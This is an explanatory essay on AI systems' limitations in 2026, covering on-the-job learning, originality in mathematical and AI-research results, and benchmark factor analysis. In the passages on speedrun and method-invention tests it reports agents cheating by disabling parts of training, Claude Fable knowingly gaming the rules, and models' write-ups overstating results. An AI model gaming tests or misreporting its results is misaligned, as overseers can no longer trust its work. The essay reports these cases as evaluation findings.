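Patel's 2025 essay made the best-known argument that the inability to learn on the job is a limitation of current AI systems. By then Patel had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. These short tasks involve only language, so they should suit a language model, yet Patel rated the results five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but would notice what the audience likes, think about what went wrong and improve over the following months. Patel thinks this ability to improve, more than raw intelligence,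 makes people useful.

Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play. The comparison is persuasive about skills that people can't put into words, but less fair to models in that they start with years' worth of general office skills. A closer comparison might be an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band every morning and has only the previous player's notes on how the band likes its songs.

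Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued that, even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on individual tasks to automate white-collar jobs within five years. Patel thought there was a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The effects would then be enormous, since copies of one model could work in every job and pool what they learned.

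Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the two of them seriously disagreed only about the date. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this kind of learning by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would first become better than people at coding, which would speed up AI research, so that an invention that seemed due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. *AI 2027* describes a gradual route, in which developers fine-tune their models on new workplace data every week, and eventually every day, until they find a more elegant method.

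The main question is whether AI can take over AI research before it can learn on the job. Much of that research is writing code and running experiments, which agents can practise in advance and check quickly. But if choosing what to investigate takes judgment that comes only from years of projects, AI's inability to learn on the job would slow down the research meant to fix it. Patel moved towards Kokotajlo's position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026).

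### Could notes and retraining be enough?

Others doubt that the problem needs a special solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks that researchers find continual learning an irresistible puzzle, but that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi, who also answered Patel at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually.

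The strongest argument for this view is that models can acquire different parts of what an employee learns in different ways. Facts about the client and the company can go into notes. Developers can use mistakes that a model makes for thousands of users to train its successor, which may be only months away. Preferences that are hard to describe can go into the context window as examples. Patel's own experience supports this last point, since the models began to make good suggestions for an essay after seeing a few rewritten paragraphs and lost that ability only when the session ended. For a recurring job such as editing one podcast's transcripts, a developer could probably fine-tune a model on a few hundred edited transcripts. The remaining skills are those that nobody can write down, that take a long time to demonstrate and that few other users need.

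Better models may also need to learn less on the job. In Qin and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 scored higher with no experience than Sonnet 4.6 did with all its experience.

Patel set out a version of this case in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and then argued against it. The main objection is that current training requires tasks that a model can repeat many times under identical conditions. A thousand agents can each practise on their own copy of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all practised on its real checkout page. Patel thinks this is one reason why models learned to operate ordinary websites and programs more slowly than they learned to code. Developers can get around this by building imitation websites, but they can't faithfully imitate an election or a court case, so in such fields a system has to learn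 a great deal from a few attempts.

Models compare worst with people on sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data. Patel estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even ten trillion is 50,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage because it leaves out what they learn by seeing and touching. It also covers only learning from scratch, whereas a trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context window. Defenders of current methods add that a developer pays for training once and then spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

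The disagreement is therefore about how much a model can learn within its context window. Amodei has remarked that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and Patel takes this as a sign that skills from short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones. Patel also argues that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them generalise, while a transcript only gets longer. The 2026 tests are consistent with that concern, since access to their history made agents faster more reliably than it improved their judgment. But the longest of those histories was far shorter than six months of work, and nobody has yet published a comparison of the two approaches over that long a period.

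Patel shortened the forecast for AI research without changing views on ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from 24 November 2026, Patel still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Both views can be right if AI research is unusually easy to practise in advance. AI could then do most of the work at an AI company while a podcast still needed a human editor.

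## Can AI systems produce original ideas?

A podcast editor improves with practice mostly by learning what other editors already know, but researchers also need ideas that nobody has had yet. Most experts AISI interviewed in 2025 considered AI's failure to generate original scientific insight a major shortcoming. A year later, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The experts' judgment is out of date for mathematics, at least if insight means solving a known problem in a new way. They could also have meant inventing a method that others can use, or choosing a question worth asking.

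In 2026 AI became very good at solving problems people posed, and made some progress in inventing methods. Hardly anyone has tested whether it can choose good questions.

### What makes an idea original?

An idea can be new to whoever has it without being new to the world. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of the problems that Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list. A model that finds such a proof in the literature has done something useful, but it hasn't had an original idea. A model can also work out something that researchers published after its training ended, in which case the idea isn't new to the world, but the model still had to invent it.

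An idea must be more than new to count as original, since almost any long string of random symbols is new. A stricter standard also requires the idea to be valuable and to go beyond combinations that experts would find obvious. But experts often find a combination obvious only after they have seen it.

The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick in two of OpenAI's AI-generated solutions, to problems that had almost nothing in common. Sauer had used the trick for years, yet was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer also mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. If recombining old tricks doesn't count as original, much of human mathematics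 isn't original either.

### Solving problems that people had posed

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive δ, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes the result as one of several cases of AI solving open problems autonomously. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the proof's core technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is strong evidence that the proof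 contained a real idea, because a lucky find rarely helps with a different problem.

The Jacobian conjecture was about sets of polynomial formulas that move each point in space to another point. It held that if a certain quantity calculated from the formulas' derivatives is a nonzero constant, other polynomial formulas can always move the points back. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the company's best model had found. The counterexample is easy to check, because a computer can calculate the quantity and confirm that two different points end up in the same place, so no formulas can move both back. Finding it was harder because there are infinitely many formulas to try.

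Both of these results are counterexamples. A counterexample needs only one suitable object, whereas a proof of a general statement usually has to cover infinitely many cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, using a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 problems in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a slightly smaller share of the AI results (about a fifth) than of the human results over the past decade (a quarter).

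OpenAI's results from October 2026 show a similar pattern. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the 372. According to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63% of the problems in the published papers and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers without such a proof and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

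One of the October solutions settled a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a single procedure can tell if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions. They had tried to extend that result to fractions by finding a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need such a formula. Finding a way to do without it is close to what people usually mean by insight.

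### Who had the ideas in the Riemann proof?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. Until October 2026, nobody had proved a limit on this error of the form x^c with any c below 1. One of OpenAI's October papers proved it for c = 7/8. For x = 10^16, this allows an error of roughly 10^14, while the full hypothesis allows roughly 10^8.

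The 7/8 result astonished experts, but Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of its originality as "nothing much". By its own description, the paper presenting the result mainly makes two existing methods compatible. If originality requires a wholly new concept, then this theorem isn't original, even though it is worthy of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work, based on Alpöge's statement. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable statement in an easier mathematical setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain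 of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

A person therefore chose the problem, the old proof to imitate and the replacement for its missing piece. Alpöge had been preparing for this since childhood. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that Claude clearly wasn't working autonomously. It's impossible to say more precisely how independently Claude worked, because Alpöge hasn't published the prompts or said how much computing power the proof took.

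OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that most of them came from one model with a single prompt to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The 7/8 result was one of the few exceptions. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof may have been more impressive than any of the October solutions, but it's harder to separate from Alpöge's.

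### Could it all be search?

A sceptic could reply that these systems try an enormous number of approaches until one passes a check, and that this isn't insight. OpenAI's model solved only about 9% of the 4,000 problems it attempted. Attempting that many makes it more likely that some are within the model's reach, but it doesn't explain how the model proved any particular theorem.

The amount of computation per solution is more relevant. Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used for an earlier result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten results in an earlier batch would cost about $2,000 in tokens, or about $200 each.

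These searches are small for a computer, but twenty million tokens is about 250 novels' worth of text, an enormous amount for a person. The model may well have tried thousands of approaches that failed for each proof, which no mathematician would have time to do. Still, blind guessing would not produce a 60-page argument in which every step has to follow from the previous ones, so the model must have been good at picking which steps to try.

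People also search by trial and error. Volunteers whose records METR studied for a test of method invention told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. In practice, the cost of each attempt is what matters. Suppose 2% of a model's ideas work. If it tries 100, it has an 87% chance of at least one success. That costs $100 if each attempt costs a dollar, but $50,000 if each attempt is a $500 experiment. A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time would have a slightly better chance with ten experiments, for $5,000. A system that depends on many attempts should therefore do much worse, compared with people, once attempts become expensive.

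### Inventing a method

Most tests of whether AI systems can invent methods have involved techniques for training AI. A computer can check whether such a technique works, as it can check results in mathematics, but it must first run an experiment that takes time and money.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which challenged models to match the gains from a training method that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning applies a pass or fail equally to every word of an attempt. With SDPO, the model looks at its failed attempt together with feedback, such as an error message, and uses what it would have written with that feedback to correct itself word by word. Models could succeed in the test with any technique that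 brought an equal improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models already knew about SDPO and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that a lack of ideas isn't the only cause of the low scores. The test also has only one target so far, and matching a method that people considered worth publishing may be harder than making a typical improvement.

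METR's test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR compared agents with these volunteers. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave agents up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

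The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR summarises such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, whereas METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun.

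The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. If the volunteers found the easy improvements first, a 1% gain in March 2026 probably cost people more than the average of $2,500. But the competition's maintainer thought many of the agents' ideas weren't very original. Most were adjustments to existing settings, although about 70% of the ideas could in principle go into the project. The agents also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

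Newer models have done better. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, from July 2026, describes a similar race to train an image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable introduced a technique based on downsampling, which reduces the detail the network has to process, and cut the time to 1.828 seconds. Fable also broke the spirit of the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its solution. The 7.6% gain remained after they removed the cheating.

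Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in August without giving the agents internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models. They chose better experiments, executed them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful techniques resembled published ones.

These results count against the view that originality was never a barrier where a computer can check an agent's work. Training speed is easy to measure, so if being able to check the work were enough, agents should have invented training methods as readily as they proved theorems. The results fit better with the idea that agents also need each attempt to use few resources. Newer models may be doing better partly because they waste fewer attempts.

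OpenAI's researchers report a similar change in their own work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises what they told the company about its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are only rough evidence, because people may underrate a tool's contribution to their own ideas, or overrate it if their employer sells the tool.

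### Six days with an open research question

Method-invention tests still specify what the agent should improve, but most research also involves deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for experiments. Members of the original research teams then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

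One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
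| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human researchers had started with. The failures came later. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and gave it up within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that the model contained no useful signal, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

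The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, and across 15 rounds a reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered their data and methods. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

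The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves, although most of the collaborators surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The two papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

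### Papers that passed peer review

AISI proposed watching for AI-written papers in top journals as a sign of progress. By then, AI systems had had some success at conferences, as Kirgis and colleagues describe. The AI company Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that the ACL conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings that year. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

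Acceptance of an AI-written paper is weak evidence of originality because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of 20 mediocre papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88%. An acceptance would be more informative if companies had to announce every submission in advance.

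OpenAI hasn't said which of the 4,000 open mathematics problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish them. Such a list could show whether the failures have something in common, such as needing a new concept, which would help identify what kind of originality AI systems still lack.

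### Is research taste what's missing?

Some OpenAI researchers say agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas deserve more time. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit this description well. Their agents had reasonable ideas but were bad at deciding which to pursue, when to give up and which criticism mattered. The collaborators couldn't agree on whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into early conclusions, so "taste" may cover several problems.

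Taste is also connected to search, because a person with good taste needs fewer attempts to find something that works. Taste therefore matters most where attempts are slow or risky. In mathematics, a model can make up for mediocre taste by trying more approaches. It can't do that with week-long experiments, let alone experiments on patients. If this is right, a model with a modest ability to choose between ideas could prove famous theorems but still write poor research papers.

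Developers might be able to train AI systems to have taste if they had a reliable judge of research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected two bad papers, which is promising, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the OpenAI researchers had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of AI for much longer in generating ideas.

Choosing a question may be the hardest test of taste, and there is little evidence on it. OpenAI gave its model a set of open problems, Epoch AI chose the training method to match, and human researchers supplied Kirgis and colleagues' questions. The October papers could be a partial exception. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond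 when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already pose questions that surprise experts, though those questions may not be important.

Another case suggests that recognising a solution's importance can be harder than finding it. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a *New Scientist* report, describes a proof by an OpenAI model that turned out to settle a harder problem than the one it was meant for, about the minimum size of the circuits needed for certain calculations. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that the proof applied to the harder problem only after OpenAI published it.

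In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, the mathematician David Manderscheid gives an example of a good question. MRI scans once required patients to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers asked whether they could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than anyone thought necessary, and developed the mathematics to do it, called compressed sensing. Manderscheid believes that current AI could have sped up this work but wouldn't have known to ask the question. Nobody has tested this. In a fair test, models and researchers would each propose questions, and experts would choose which to pursue without knowing where they came from. But it might take years to find out which questions produced results.

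### Solving a problem and understanding it

Many mathematicians object to measuring originality by solved problems. In September 2026, Fields medallists published an open letter arguing that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its open problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said solving them was only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that by October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter.

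Nobody used to be able to solve a famous problem without understanding it deeply, and others learned new techniques from the solution. With AI, people can get a solution without that understanding. Claude's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in words ran to 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. The Fields medallist Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, thinks mathematicians have learned "almost nothing" from it and compares the approach to strip-mining.

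AI results in mathematics differ in how much mathematicians can learn from them. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a *Guardian* report, the mathematician Geordie Williamson contrasts two of Alpöge's results. Mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample, and it showed them that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. Huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, followed a month later, but with no indication of how anyone had achieved it. The unit distance proof gave people a technique they could reuse within days.

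Tao's verdict on the Riemann proof may also be premature. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that the code has shrunk from 17 million lines to 76,000 and that Fields medallists are starting to understand it. The essay's greater concern is where new problems will come from. Mathematicians have usually come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and this also taught them to recognize promising techniques. If AI settles each old conjecture in a few hours and people no longer struggle with them, new ones will have to come from someone or something else.

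## Are these separate limitations, or one measured in several ways?

In 2026 the best AI models proved famous theorems, yet they still invented facts and repeated mistakes that users had already corrected. These failures may have separate causes, or both may come from weakness in one general ability that matters less in mathematics.

Anyone forecasting when AI will automate most cognitive labour needs to know whether these limitations are separate. If progress in every category on AISI's map depends on one ability, a single trend can be used to forecast them all. If the categories are independent and most jobs need all of them, the date depends on the slowest one. Suppose five categories reach the necessary level in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2036. AI couldn't do a job that needs all five until 2036, even though the average date is just before 2030.

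### How researchers find a common factor

Researchers begin with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares the models to people taking a test and the benchmarks to the test's questions, though only as a mathematical analogy. Researchers rescale every column to the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, this component captures most of the variation in the table. Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each.

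When every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

where K is the number of benchmarks. Five unrelated benchmarks give 20%, and five with a correlation of 0.71 give 77%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical tests of human intelligence. Some of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children between five and fifteen. Krakauer therefore measured how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. After this adjustment, the average correlation between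 benchmarks was 0.71 and the first component's share was 77%, so release dates explain only part of the agreement.

Three other analyses also found one large factor: one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one by Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites, and one in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor |
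|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

Epoch AI's share may be lowest because its benchmarks are more varied and include video and computer control. It also had to estimate missing scores. The choice of tests and models can change the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

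A large first factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists, either. Krakauer mentions an alternative explanation, dating back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916, that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. If there were 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each benchmark needed 60 of them picked at random, any two benchmarks would share 36 skills on average, so their scores would have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With five such benchmarks, the first component would account for 68% of the variation, even though the skills are unrelated.

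Epoch AI describes two similar possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, and everything improves with it. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. But in a contingent world, a single trend holds only while developers keep paying for progress in every ability, and a category that nobody funds could stall.

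Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models dominated it. The component combines strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics, and it was only borderline significant. The weakness at mathematics was already fading by the following spring. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general level in mathematics. Anthropic may have worked harder on mathematics, or progress in other areas may have carried over.

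### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that models differ in one ability and then estimates how much of it each has. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 5, a model 0.2 units above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 0.2 units below it scores 27%.

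The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. For example, if a 2024 model is half a unit above an old model on an easy benchmark and half a unit below a new model on a hard one, the new model is one unit above the old one. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and these numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

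The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but Ho and colleagues had fitted it to those same scores. METR's time horizons are a fairer test because, according to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index didn't include them at its launch. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

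This is the best evidence that short questions and long tasks draw on something in common. It is limited because both measures rise with release date and because METR's tasks, like most benchmarks, are scored automatically.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but these don't show whether one field is improving faster than another. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this is because the method scales every index to the level of the general one.

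### What a common factor leaves out

Factor analysis relies on differences in scores, so it can miss an ability that all people have and can't detect one that every model lacks. If every model in a table scored zero on a memory test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*, one factor could still explain all the variation in the table.

AI's abilities can therefore be very jagged compared with people's, even if one number ranks the models almost perfectly. Margondai and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of their attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. When the test came out in 2025, leading AI systems scored below 5%, although some had already outscored experts on graduate-level science questions.

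Most benchmarks also test work that is easy to check, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different ones. This suggests that category hardly matters among the four it compares, which are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". A common factor among these is weak evidence of how well AI systems make strategic decisions, or of whether an agent would be better at a job in its second month than in its first.

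Results from outside this area suggest that the limitations are more separate. Agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy, though partly because of how researchers measured it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and models seemed to struggle to learn from experience on it.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on the ECI but differ by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work. This gap is weaker evidence of separate limitations than it looks. If a test has a correlation of 0.8 with the index, models with the same index value still vary on the test 60% as much as models in general do, because √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6. Models that tie on the index can therefore be expected to differ widely on some other tests, even when a general ability is strong.

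Some abilities may trade off against each other. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) split the results of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks into a general factor and a remainder for each benchmark. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor, but size made almost no difference to the remainder for following instructions. Models set up for instructions in a chat format scored much higher on that remainder and lower on the one for "soft", loosely structured reasoning. The gain was very stable across repeated analyses, but the loss was much less stable, and neither result proves that the tuning caused it.

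Krakauer looked for trade-offs by subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks' scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because removing what five scores have in common leaves remainders that roughly cancel out. It is more informative that competition mathematics still clustered with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with coding.

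Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group had only four models, too few to establish a decline.

### How one limitation leads to another

Separate abilities can also improve together because one depends on another. AISI identifies two such links: training is easier when results are easy to check, and small errors compound over a long task.

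Suppose the agent studying cargo bikes needs 300 figures for its report and invents 1% of them. If the errors are independent, only 5% of its reports will be free of invented figures (0.99^300). A developer then trains the agent to look up each figure in its source before using it, which catches nine out of ten inventions. The rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.1%, and 74% of the reports are free of them. The three-week study now usually avoids a failure it almost always had before, though the agent is no better at planning or remembering. The same change would appear as progress on long tasks in one benchmark and as progress on reliability in a benchmark of hallucinations.

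The developer could train this habit because a program can check whether a source contains a number. Checking whether the agent is studying the right question is hard to automate, and a report with 300 accurate figures may still be useless to the client if it answers the wrong question. The habit also wouldn't help the agent remember next month that the client dislikes pie charts.

Poor performance on long tasks thus seems to result partly from other limitations. The inability to learn on the job is probably more independent, since an agent can complete one task without error and still start the next with no memory of it. A forecaster could reasonably expect reliability and task length to improve together, but would need separate evidence about learning.

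### Does the limit belong to the model?

Some apparent limitations of AI would disappear if someone changed the scaffold, the prompt or the test. This matters for forecasting because an engineer may be able to fix a scaffold in days, while a weakness in the model may last until the next round of training or longer.

Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. *Continual Learning Exam* compared two scaffolds using the same six models, so the difference in pass rates can't come from the models alone. Rewording a request tests the prompt in the same way. But if a harmless rewording changes the result, the model's sensitivity to wording is itself a limitation.

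Changing one thing at a time can mislead researchers when a model needs a good scaffold to perform well. Suppose an old model scores 20% with a basic scaffold and 25% with a better one, while a new model scores 30% and 60%. The better scaffold adds 5 points for the old model and 30 for the new one. Researchers who tried it only on the old model would conclude that scaffolds barely matter. If they compared only the old model using the basic scaffold with the new model using the better one, they would attribute too much of the 40-point gain to the new model.

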